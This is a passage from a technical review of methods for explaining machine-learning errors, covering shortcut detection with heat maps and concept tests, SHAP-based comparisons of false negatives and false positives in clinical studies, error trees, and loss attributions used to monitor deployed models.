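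The last method ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. If the model relied on the signal and the test image contained it, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. This worked for all three signals, even the blur, but only if the user chose a test image with the signal and noticed what the top-ranked images had in common. A common check on such rankings is to count how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image. Shortcut models did better on this check than sound ones, so it could give users more confidence in a faulty model.

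### Whether people notice the shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Only some were told about possible shortcuts. Each participant saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

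| Explanation shown | Not told, sound model | Not told, shortcut model | Told, sound model | Told, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told about shortcuts and saw TCAV results rejected the shortcut model, giving it a median rating of 2. Among people who had not been told, those who saw heat maps or TCAV results gave the shortcut model a median of 3 and the sound model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team whose reviewers all gave a model a 3 might well use it. Influential images made people no more doubtful about the shortcut model than about the sound one. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, since they know what belongs in the image, but this study didn't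 test them.

People can also miss a fault that most would find shocking. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people eight predictions from a model of who would pass the US bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Of the 28 people who saw little more than the predictions, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. Adding accurate but unhelpful details, such as the model's accuracy and profiles of similar candidates, made people less likely to notice such a problem. Nobody worked out the full rule. The study shows that accurate explanations can distract people from a fault, but it doesn't show that SHAP would have failed, because the researchers deliberately left out feature importance, which could have revealed the rule.

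### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a reply published the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that the problem might lie with the people reading the explanations. They replaced the human reader with a trained classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without it on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned to tell from a single explanation which group a model came from. It was trained on explanations from 70 models in each group and tested on those from the other 30. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

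On flat shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps, 80% to 89% with influential training images and 71% to 74% with concepts. On three-dimensional shapes, heat maps gave at least 98% accuracy for all three signals (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture). Accuracy was about as high for pictures from an unrelated class with no signal, where the maps showed no sign of a shortcut that a person could recognise.

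Cardozo and colleagues also object to the earlier measures. In their tests, heat maps of random noise scored 0.996 on both the cause-for-concern and false-alarm measures, slightly higher than ideal heat maps, so the measures couldn't distinguish a perfect method from a useless one. But Adebayo and colleagues had estimated the similarity of two images of random noise at less than 0.00023. The two teams must have calculated the similarity index differently, so the objection may not apply to the original figures.

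According to the reply's subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, but this is more than the experiment showed. The classifier was trained on models with the same planted signal that it later had to detect. To use it on a real model, an auditor would need dozens of similar models with and without the shortcut, and she would have to know what the shortcut was to build them. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Heat maps can contain traces of a shortcut, but neither paper offers a way to recognize those traces when someone has only one model and doesn't already suspect the shortcut.

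### False alarms in later tests

Tests from 2025 and 2026 have mostly strengthened the finding about false alarms. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. The models trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

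Five attribution methods, including a version of SHAP, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups of models. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue or an irrelevant one in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-finding filter that doesn't use the model produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly respond to whatever stands out in the picture.

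The maps gave the watermark even more importance for models trained without watermarks. They were not entirely wrong, because the watermark slightly affected these models' outputs. Their area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images had watermarks. But a user who concluded from a map that the model had learned a shortcut would be wrong. The study used one type of network and default settings, so other networks or settings might do better.

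The problem also occurs with tables and text. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, added a misleading feature to tables, images and text only at test time, when the model could no longer learn from it. SHAP, LIME and two other methods all tended to shift importance towards that feature.

Concept methods can also raise false alarms, although TCAV did well on this in 2022. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted a microscope-lens artifact into skin images and audited a model trained without it. As the artifact's association with melanoma in the audit images grew stronger, a standard probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to it. Scores based on TCAV's concept vectors also stayed high. Both methods reflected a correlation in the audit data rather than anything the model had learned. The new method, ICON,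 considers all the listed concepts together and attributed less than 1% of the total importance to the artifact.

These experiments all use artificial signals. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested heat maps on real differences between hospitals. They trained two chest X-ray models on data from one US hospital and applied them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, making 303,768 decisions with each model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were wrong. If heat outside the chest is a warning sign, wrong flags should have less of their heat on the chest than correct ones.

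For the most part, the heat maps didn't reveal which flags were wrong. With one model, the share of heat on the chest, adjusted for the chest's size, separated correct from wrong flags with an area under the curve of 0.48 (0.5 is chance) at the original hospital, while the model's own confidence reached 0.65. In Hanoi, the heat-map measure reached 0.62 and confidence 0.69. Adding the heat-map measure to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about 0.01 at any site. The measure is crude because it ignores where on the chest the heat falls, and a radiologist might see more in the map. It also wouldn't detect a shortcut on the chest itself, such as a chest drain.

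### Looking at many explanations together

The most encouraging results come from pooling explanations instead of reading them one by one. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, trained sound classifiers on clips in which, for example, applause always came with laughter. They extracted the moments that most influenced each prediction and had six audio-language models describe them. A language model looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 clips of the same class, and kept a concept only if at least three of the six models produced it.

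Four of the five classifiers had learned to rely on the sound planted in their training clips, and the method identified three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speech for liquids. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it returned only "continuous sound". The fifth classifier had ignored its planted sound, a ticking clock, and the method did not flag it. Nobody had to specify what to look for, which makes this the clearest case of explanations raising a suspicion. However, the planted sounds are easy to hear and name, and each was present in every training clip of its class. The method also listed "beep" and "explosion" for an applause classifier trained without laughter, so a person would still have to decide which concepts to investigate.

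Pooling explanations has had mixed results with images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averaged saliency within recognisable parts of each picture and revealed a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy. Delzer and Bender found that an older method, which sorts heat maps into clusters, worked poorly when features were complex or when very few images lacked the shortcut. Slice discovery and concept counterfactuals have also recovered planted faults, but they start from labelled errors.

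Another option is to test a long list of possible shortcuts. Rane and colleagues used ICON to check a model that predicts binge drinking from brain scans against 30 concepts, and identified the participants' sex as a shortcut. ICON also gives the share of the model's internal activity that none of the listed concepts explains. A large share may mean that the list is missing a shortcut, but it doesn't reveal which one, and it can also arise when the model represents a listed concept in a way ICON can't capture. Lists are especially useful for shortcuts that people can't see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can identify a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. The same researchers had earlier compared heat maps for Alzheimer's disease with heat maps for sex and race and found that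 Alzheimer's models used both attributes, which someone looking only at the disease maps would not have known to look for.

On this evidence, explanations are better at supporting a suspicion about something visible than at raising one. To check a suspected tag, Adebayo and colleagues advise making heat maps of images that contain it, for the class it is associated with. But a sound model's map may also highlight the tag, so the highlighting doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Their spurious score is a more direct test that needs no explanation method. It counts how many predictions change when the tag is added to images without it. A developer who suspects the lactate input in the ward model could run a similar test by replacing "no result on file" with a normal result for a few hundred patients and measuring how much their scores change.

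## Comparing false negatives and false positives in clinical studies

Most clinical studies that try to explain a model's errors start from ordinary SHAP values, which are usually already available. The researchers compute these values for the test patients, use the labels to sort the patients into true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, and look for differences between the groups. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review, found that 56 of the studies it covered (29.5%) used explanation methods, most often SHAP. At least one reporting checklist, discussed later, includes this kind of comparison.

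The simplest comparison shows one patient from each group. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which presents a dementia risk score, prints one SHAP chart each for a true positive, a true negative, a false positive and a false negative. *An Optimized and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Diabetes Prediction* (2026) does similarly and reports that the misclassified patients had blood-sugar readings close to the diagnostic threshold. The false positives also had risk factors such as a high body-mass index, while the false negatives had few. Any sensible model would score borderline patients this way, so these charts show that the cases were hard rather than revealing a fault in the model. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, also cautions that SHAP explanations can be unstable near the decision boundary, which is where these errors were.

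### Counting contributions that point the wrong way

Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from failure*, built a software tool that compares errors systematically. They used the records of 7,690 adult emergency department patients with sepsis-related diagnosis codes to develop four types of model that predict admission to intensive care. They trained the models on 5,383 of these patients and tested them on the other 2,307. The best model used boosted decision trees and had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84. It misclassified 262 test patients, with 143 false negatives and 119 false positives.

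In a false negative the score was too low, so the tool treats every feature with a negative SHAP value as having contributed to the error. In a false positive it does the same with every positive value. For each feature, it then counts the errors in which the feature pointed the wrong way, and averages the feature's SHAP values and measured values over those cases. These were among the top features:

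| Error type | Feature | Errors in which it pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| False negative | Long-term endocrine prescription | 67 of 143 (46.9%) |
| False negative | No blood gas test on admission | 52 of 143 (36.4%) |
| False negative | Lowest systolic blood pressure, 121 on average | 129 of 143 (90.2%) |
| False positive | Blood gas test on admission | 55 of 119 (46.2%) |
| False positive | Ethnicity missing from the record | 88 of 119 (73.9%) |
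| False positive | Lowest systolic blood pressure, 82 on average | 17 of 119 (14.3%) |

Blood pressure could be a top feature for false positives with only 17 cases because the tool ranks features by their average SHAP value, not by these counts.

The rule's arithmetic is sound, because a negative contribution moves the score away from the label when the patient is later admitted. But Li and colleagues call such a contribution erroneous, which assumes that every feature should move the score towards the eventual outcome. The two men on the invented ward had identical inputs, yet the rule classes the contributions of the absent lactate result, the blood pressure and the heart rate as erroneous only for the man who went to intensive care, not for the man who went home.

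The blood pressure results have the same problem. A systolic pressure of 121 is normal and one of 82 is dangerously low, so a good model should lower its estimate for a patient at 121 and raise it for a patient at 82. The tool lists both as sources of error. Li and colleagues also describe their SHAP values as contributions to the model's performance, but only SHAP values computed on the loss measure that.

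### Choosing the comparison group

Normal blood pressure lowered the score in 90% of the false negatives. This figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for the true negatives, which Li and colleagues don't give. Suppose blood pressure lowered the score for 20 of the 22 missed patients (91%) on the invented ward. The table shows two possible results for the 933 patients who correctly received no alarm.

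| | Equally common among true negatives | Less common among true negatives |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives whose score it lowered | 20 of 22 (91%) | 20 of 22 (91%) |
| True negatives whose score it lowered | 849 of 933 (91%) | 560 of 933 (60%) |
| Admission rate, no alarm and score lowered | 20 of 869 (2.3%) | 20 of 580 (3.4%) |
| Admission rate, no alarm and score not lowered | 2 of 86 (2.3%) | 2 of 375 (0.5%) |

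If the contribution is equally common among false negatives and true negatives, it doesn't help a reviewer explain why the model missed these patients. If it is less common among true negatives, patients with reassuring blood pressure went to intensive care more than six times as often as the other patients without an alarm. That difference would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove a fault in the model. Patients who stayed below the threshold even though their blood pressure didn't lower their score probably had other reassuring results, and may really have been at lower risk.

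The reviewer can check this against the model's scores. If the 580 patients had an average score of about 3.4%, the model predicted about 20 admissions and estimated the group's risk correctly. If their average score was 1.5%, it predicted about nine admissions when there were 20, so it underestimated the group's risk. The weight it gives to blood pressure would then be a plausible cause.

Comparing missed patients with caught ones can be misleading. Suppose blood pressure lowered the score of only 6 of the 18 true positives (33%), compared with 91% of the missed patients. Some gap like this is almost inevitable, even with the best possible model, because the alarm depends on the score, so patients whose inputs lowered their score are more likely to end up below the threshold. The comparison can suggest why a missed patient's score was low, but it can't show that the low score was a mistake.

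By this standard, the blood gas result is a more useful lead than the blood pressure result. The model may have learned to associate a missing test with lower risk, as with lactate on the invented ward. A hospital could check this by comparing the average score with the admission rate among all patients who had no blood gas test.

### Training a second model to predict the errors

In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) analysed their model's errors in three ways. Continuous renal replacement therapy is a slow form of dialysis for patients too ill for ordinary dialysis, and about half of the adults who start it die. The model, trained on records from two hospital systems in Los Angeles, predicts whether a patient should start the therapy. The label is positive if the patient's kidneys recovered or the patient moved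 to ordinary dialysis, and negative if the patient died or moved to comfort care. A false negative is therefore a patient who did well on the therapy although the model predicted that they should not start it.

The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.848. The researchers examined its errors in 3,282 test cases, including patients treated for more than a week. They first sorted the SHAP values by outcome group and found that the ten most important features in each group overlapped heavily with those for the whole test set. Lucic and colleagues had found a similar overlap when they applied LIME to sales forecasts.

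They then used the software package Mealy to train an error tree, a second model that predicts whether the first one is right. Dataiku's *Introduction to Model Error Analysis* describes the method. The user marks the first model's prediction for each labelled test case as correct or wrong. Mealy trains a decision tree on some of these cases to predict the mark from the features, and checks the tree on the rest. Each end point of the tree, called a leaf, is a group of similar cases. A leaf's local error is the share of the first model's predictions in it that are wrong, and its fraction of total error is the share of all the first model's errors that fall in it.

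The invented ward model made 49 errors in 1,000 predictions. If one leaf held 60 fast-breathing patients with no lactate result, and the model was wrong about 15 of them, the leaf's local error would be 25% and its fraction of total error 31%. Dataiku's software ranks leaves by fraction of total error by default, according to the package's technical documentation, *mealy.error_analyzer*, so a very large leaf can come first even if its error rate is ordinary.

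In the kidney study, the tree selected different conditions, laboratory tests and medications from those that SHAP ranked highest. These results are compatible because SHAP ranks features by how much they change the model's score, whereas the tree selects features associated with the model's errors. A feature that the model almost ignores will have small SHAP values, but it may still identify a group of patients for whom the model performs poorly. An error tree can find such groups, which sorting features by SHAP value cannot reveal.

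The tree doesn't show why the model is wrong about a group. Zamanzadeh and colleagues write that the tree's features "contributed to" the errors, but Dataiku's wording, "correlated with" failures, is more careful. Much of the error in a leaf may be irreducible, especially where about half of patients die. A 40% error rate in a leaf is suspicious only if the model's own scores implied a lower rate.

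Dataiku's built-in check on the tree is also weak. It compares the model's accuracy with the share of predictions that the tree labels as correct, and warns the user if they differ by more than 10 percentage points. The ward model is right 95.1% of the time, so a tree that labelled every prediction as correct would be off by only 4.9 points and would pass the check without finding any errors.

Chance is another problem. Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, describe a tree that compares the model's performance on the two sides of each possible split, *L* and *R*, and chooses the split with the largest value of

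$$s = \left(\frac{\hat{\mu}_L - \hat{\mu}_R}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2$$

Here the two averages can be error rates, and SE is the standard error of their difference. Suppose the ward model misclassifies 20 of 200 patients without a lactate result and 29 of 800 patients with one. The error rates differ by 6.4 percentage points with a standard error of 2.2, so *s* is about 8.2. If the two groups really had the same error rate, *s* would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. But the algorithm tries every cut-off on every feature and keeps the largest *s*, so 8.2 could easily arise by chance.

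Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest building the tree on one part of the data and estimating the error rates on another. They add that single trees can vary a lot. Averaging many trees reduces this variation but no longer gives a readable list of patient groups. In *Detecting algorithmic bias in medical-AI models using conformal trees*, Smith, Holder and colleagues (2023) fit a tree to the size of a sepsis model's errors and account for chance by putting an interval around the estimate for each group.

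In their third analysis, Zamanzadeh and colleagues compared the patients' features directly. After correction for the number of tests, 10 features differed between false negatives and true positives, and 36 differed between false positives and true negatives. Some of the features with the largest differences were also among the most important to the model. The researchers suggest that the model may be using these features to separate patients incorrectly, perhaps because of confounding. But the patients in each comparison have the same label and different predictions, so the two groups would differ in the features the model uses even if it used them well.

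Some of the 36 differences may also come from how the researchers built the dataset. They included control patients who never had the therapy and labelled them all negative for that reason. Many of these patients were probably easy true negatives who had little in common with people dying on dialysis.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) found that error trees for image classifiers isolated errors better when they compared images with the same true class than when they compared images with the same predicted class. This would be expected if the model's own behaviour already separates errors from correct predictions within a true class. But a clinician who doesn't yet know the outcome can't use a tree that applies only to patients who will deteriorate, so she needs one built on patients with the same prediction.

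### Missed cancers and missed cognitive impairment

Ucuzal and Kıvrak (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Ovarian Cancer*, examined false negatives closely. Their model used blood tests and age to classify ovarian masses in 309 patients, 140 of whom had cancer. It was 89% accurate but missed about 18% of the cancers. The SHAP values of the tumour markers HE4 and CA125 were about 40% smaller in magnitude in the missed cancers than in those the model caught.

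The missed cancers followed two patterns. In about 70%, the markers were raised but stayed below the levels at which the model's estimate climbs steeply, and other features, such as a young age, lowered the score. In the other roughly 30%, both markers were low. The total number of missed cancers is uncertain. It is 27 in the text and 8 in the table of outcomes, but the table seems to have cancer and benign swapped, and correcting this gives 25. The second pattern therefore probably applies to about eight patients.

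HE4 was the model's most important feature, so the cancers it missed were always likely to have weak marker contributions. This finding describes the missed cases but doesn't show that the model used their blood results incorrectly. Ucuzal and Kıvrak would have had to look at benign masses with similar blood results to show that. If most patients with such results have benign masses, "benign" was a reasonable prediction.

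They conclude that the errors are not random and occur in patients with early-stage tumours or with tumour types that produce little of the two markers. This is medically plausible, but they had no data on stage or tumour type. It could be tested against pathology reports. Their account of another marker, AFP, is inconsistent. They list high AFP among the features that made missed cancers look benign, but in their worked example low AFP pushed the prediction towards benign more than any other feature.

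*SpeechDETECT* (Zolnoori, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison with true negatives that the ovarian study lacks. Its model detects cognitive impairment from recordings of people describing a picture. In the test set, the model caught 28 impaired people and missed 6, and it cleared 30 healthy people and wrongly flagged 6. The researchers compared the groups on eight acoustic features and on the MMSE, a 30-point test of memory and thinking that was not an input to the model. The table gives the averages for the MMSE and for the three acoustic features that differed between missed and caught people.

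| | Impaired, missed (6) | Impaired, caught (28) | Healthy, cleared (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonation rate (transformed) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Jitter (small variations in pitch) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MFCC (shape of the sound spectrum) | 1.26 | −0.35 | 0.59 |
| MMSE score | 20.5 | 18.3 | 28.8 |

The missed people sounded much more like the healthy people than like the impaired people the model detected. Zolnoori and colleagues report no significant acoustic difference between the missed and healthy groups, although the *p*-value for MFCC was 0.06, below their own cut-off of 0.1. With only six missed people, the study could have failed to detect other real differences. The MMSE clearly separated the two groups. This is partly expected, because the diagnoses drew on neuropsychological assessments. Still, it suggests that the model missed these people because it lacked information about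 them, not because it misused the information it had. Of the patient studies covered here, this one comes closest to identifying a cause of the errors.

The researchers also suggest that some patients with early impairment may still speak normally. The MMSE scores offer little support for this, since the people the model missed did not score significantly higher than those it detected.

### Trigger words in comments and clinical notes

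Researchers outside medicine also sort explanations by outcome. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) trained a language model to flag toxic comments on news sites. It was 94% accurate on 4,000 test comments, but it missed 120 of the 316 toxic ones (false negatives) and flagged 118 non-toxic ones (false positives). The researchers applied SHAP and integrated gradients to selected examples, favouring high-confidence predictions.

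In the false positives, they found attribution concentrated on a single loaded word, as in a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton that contained no direct insult. They describe the attribution in the false negatives as weak and spread out, and infer that the model performs poorly when hostility is implied rather than stated. They don't count how many of the 238 errors fit these descriptions or show an explanation for any missed comment.

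Both patterns are less informative when compared with correct predictions. SHAP also picked out a few insulting words in toxic comments that the model correctly flagged, so reliance on strong words produced correct flags as well as wrong ones. One would also expect weak attribution in any comment the model doesn't flag, including many of the 3,566 harmless comments it correctly let through. As with the lactate input, one could test directly whether the suspected word caused the flag by replacing it with a neutral word and seeing whether the flag disappears. This wouldn't show whether the model was wrong to rely on the word in general.

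Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Detection of Prophylactic Indication Mentions for Stress-Related Mucosal Disease*, had two pharmacists read every wrong prediction in their test set. Their model searches Chinese hospital notes for reasons to give a patient drugs that prevent stomach bleeding. On 571 notes, it made 23 false positives and 16 false negatives. One false positive, with a predicted probability of 0.99, was a scan report of suspected bleeding around the brain. Under the guideline, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding is a reason to give the drugs, but a new bleed in the head is not. The word "bleeding" probably caused the error. It was one of the two most important words in the SHAP ranking, but the researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the note.

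Jiang and colleagues had better evidence for one of the false negatives. An operation of more than three hours is a reason to give the drugs, and the missed note recorded an operation that began at 1 p.m. and ended at 6 p.m. The model gave it a probability of 0.04. A simple rule-based program that subtracted the times flagged the note, so the necessary information was there, but the model works from word frequencies and can't do the subtraction. They chose these two notes as typical examples and don't say how many errors had either cause.

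## Attributing the error itself to features and training data

The clinical studies that sorted SHAP values by outcome computed those values on the prediction and used the labels only afterwards. Shapley values can also be computed on the loss, which depends on the label. Each value then measures how much a feature raised or lowered the error on a case. Influence functions also start from the loss, but they trace it to training examples instead of features.

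### Splitting the loss among the inputs

SHAP on the prediction averages the change in the model's output as each feature is added. The loss version averages the change in the loss:

$$\phi_i(x,y) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[\ell\bigl(F(x_{S \cup \{i\}}),\, y\bigr) - \ell\bigl(F(x_S),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before, with *y* for the label and ℓ for the loss. A positive value means that the feature moved the prediction away from the label. (Covert and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the loss, so their values have the opposite sign.)

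A model with two features shows what the label adds. The model's output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the event and the probability of no event. The output starts at −1, feature A adds 2 and feature B subtracts 2. The loss is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

| Features known | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Loss if the event occurs | Loss if it does not |
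|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.31 |
| A only | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| B only | −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| A and B | −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.31 |

Suppose the event occurs. Feature A lowers the loss by 1.00 if it comes first (from 1.31 to 0.31) and by 1.74 if it comes second (from 3.05 to 1.31), so its attribution is the average, about −1.37. B's is +1.37. If the event does not occur, A gets +0.63 and B gets −0.63. The ordinary SHAP values are +2 for A and −2 for B in both cases.

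For a single patient, attributing the loss adds little to the ordinary bars. Any rise in the log-odds lowers the loss when the event occurs and raises it when the event does not. In an additive model like this one, a feature that raises the score must therefore get a negative loss attribution in the first case and a positive one in the second. The label determines only the sign and size of the attribution, and anyone with the ordinary bars and the label could work out the sign. Li and colleagues used the same rule to count contributions that pointed the wrong way.

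The attributions also leave part of the loss unexplained, because they add up only to the difference between the loss of the full prediction and the loss of the starting prediction. In the example they add up to zero, because the final log-odds equal the starting log-odds, yet the loss is still 1.31 if the event occurs. For the missed patient on the invented ward, they would add up to −0.15 and leave the remaining squared loss of 0.77 unexplained.

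The method is more useful when a developer averages over many cases. Suppose 100 patients have feature A but not B. A raises the predicted risk for each of them from 27% to 73%, so its attribution is −1 for every patient who has the event and +1 for every patient who doesn't. If 73 of them have the event, the average is −0.46, and A improves the predictions. Now suppose the hospital changes how it records A, and only 27 of the next 100 such patients have the event. The average becomes +0.46, and A worsens the predictions. A developer couldn't detect this change from a single patient's attribution, which is either −1 or +1 in both groups.

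However, a feature with a negative average can still contribute to the model's error. If 60 of the 100 patients had the event, the average would be −0.20, and A would appear helpful even though the model's prediction of 73% was too high. It is better to compare the average with −0.46, the value that the model's predictions imply.

The calculation is practical. *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) splits a neural network's loss in this way and reports that 1,000 cases take about a minute on an ordinary laptop. For models built from decision trees, *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a page of the SHAP documentation, notes that the starting loss depends on the label, as it does in the table above.

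The documentation also limits this option to a version of SHAP that treats features as independent. Lundberg and colleagues explain that SHAP values for the output can't simply be converted into values for the loss, so their software compares each case with reference cases one at a time. They used 200 reference cases. The software fills in a withheld feature from a reference case even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. Whether a feature appears to contribute to an error can depend on how the calculation withholds features. In a small network linking smoking, cancer, X-ray results and breathlessness, *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (2020) finds that the X-ray contributes 0.0072 to the loss on one case if the calculation follows correlations between variables, but nothing if it counts only direct effects.

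### Monitoring a model of procedure times

Lundberg and colleagues tested loss attribution on records of 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals. Their model used 2,185 features to predict how long each patient would spend in the procedure room. They trained it on the first year of data and ran it on the next three years as if the hospitals were using it. They plotted each feature's loss attributions over time.

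The researchers planted one fault by swapping the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 two-thirds of the way through the data. A software update might introduce this kind of coding error. The swap had no visible effect on the model's overall squared error, because those two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures, but the plot for the room 6 feature moved clearly from negative to positive values at the swap. Monitoring the inputs alone might also have missed the error because, as the researchers point out, swapping two rooms that are used equally often doesn't change how often each room appears in the data.

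The plots also revealed two problems that nobody had planted or noticed during data cleaning:

- The general anaesthesia feature had a spike in loss shortly after the training year. At one hospital, a configuration fault had broken the link between the anaesthetist's note and the field for the type of anaesthesia, which stayed blank for some procedures.
- A feature marking atrial fibrillation ablation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat, lowered the loss at first but was raising it by the end. The hospital had adopted a faster freezing technique, better catheters and specialised technologists, so the procedures had become shorter than the model expected.

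Someone watching only the overall error would have seen a rise after the training year, which is normal when a model is used on new data, and then short spikes that were hard to tell from random variation. The attributions showed which feature to investigate, but not what had happened to it. The researchers learned about the broken link and the new catheters by going back to the hospital.

The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms such monitoring would produce. The researchers present only three plots, and a test at the usual 5% level on all 2,185 features would flag about 109 of them even if nothing had changed. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drift in the ablation feature (*p* = 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹), but smaller problems could be hard to tell apart from false alarms. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the label is available as soon as the patient leaves the room.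 For a model that predicts five-year survival, the same plots would not be available for years.

The same attributions can show what a model relies on when it is right. The time of day lowered the loss most just after 7:30 and 8:30 a.m., when these hospitals schedule long elective operations. The model was using the time of day to recognise these operations, so a change to the schedule could make its predictions worse.

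Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, planted a different fault, which loss attributions revealed in only some of the people. They trained a mortality model on US health survey data from 1999 to 2008 and tested it on data from 2009 to 2014. In the last four years of the test data, they converted body weight from kilograms to pounds, so that a person weighing 80 kg appeared to weigh 176 kg. The loss attributions for weight then rose well above the expected level among people who died, but not among people who survived. The model had learned to associate higher weight with lower risk, so the false weights made it more confident that people would live, which lowered its loss for the survivors. Most people in such a survey survive, so an average over everyone could hide the fault.

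They also found a difference they hadn't planted. Blood lead raised the loss much more in the later data than in the training data, which helped explain why the model did worse on the later data. As a check, they removed blood lead for the ten people in each dataset whose loss it affected most, and removing it had a larger effect in the later data. This check is limited because it covers only ten extreme cases in each dataset. Dividing the whole fall in accuracy among its possible causes requires other methods, covered later.

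### What models that predict movement use

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby pedestrians and vehicles will go. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) used loss attribution to test whether the leading models of the time owed part of their accuracy to reasoning about how people and vehicles react to one another, as their developers had claimed.

The researchers treated the past path of the target, the person or vehicle being predicted, as one feature and each neighbour as another. They withheld a neighbour by cutting its connection to the target inside the model, and withheld the past path by replacing it with that of a stationary target. They then ran the Shapley calculation on the prediction error, took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour in each scene and averaged it over all scenes.

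On three standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, this average was close to zero. A neighbour copied in at random from another time or place contributed almost as much as a real one. Nearly all the accuracy came from the target's own past path. The result was different for basketball players, whose movements depend heavily on one another. The researchers also removed all neighbours at once and measured the average distance between the true path and the closest of the model's predicted paths. The table gives the results for Trajectron++, a leading model, and for a version the researchers had strengthened. Distances are comparable only within a row.

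| Data | Trajectron++, with neighbours | Trajectron++, without | Stronger version, with neighbours | Stronger version, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Campus traffic (SDD) | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| City driving (nuScenes) | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Basketball (SportVU) | 4.86 | 6.62 | 4.78 | 7.49 |

The basketball results show that these models can learn to use neighbours. In the street recordings, neighbours apparently added little useful information because most people keep going. Makansi and colleagues caution that a value near zero doesn't prove that neighbours have no influence, since a model may have failed to learn an influence that exists. An average over a whole dataset can also hide rare scenes in which a neighbour matters.

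The finding suggests a cause of errors that ordinary accuracy figures do not show. If a pedestrian steps aside to avoid a cyclist and the model predicts a straight path, the error probably occurred because the model did not use information about the cyclist. An investigator could check this by deleting the cyclist from the scene and seeing whether the prediction changes.

### Tracing an error to training examples

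Features describe the case that went wrong, but the fault may lie in the data from which the model learned. The direct way to test a training example is to remove it, retrain the model and measure the loss on the misjudged case again. Doing this for thousands of examples is usually too slow. The influence functions of Koh and Liang, mentioned earlier as a way to rank training examples, estimate the result without retraining:

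$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,g_{\text{test}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, g_z(\hat\theta)$$

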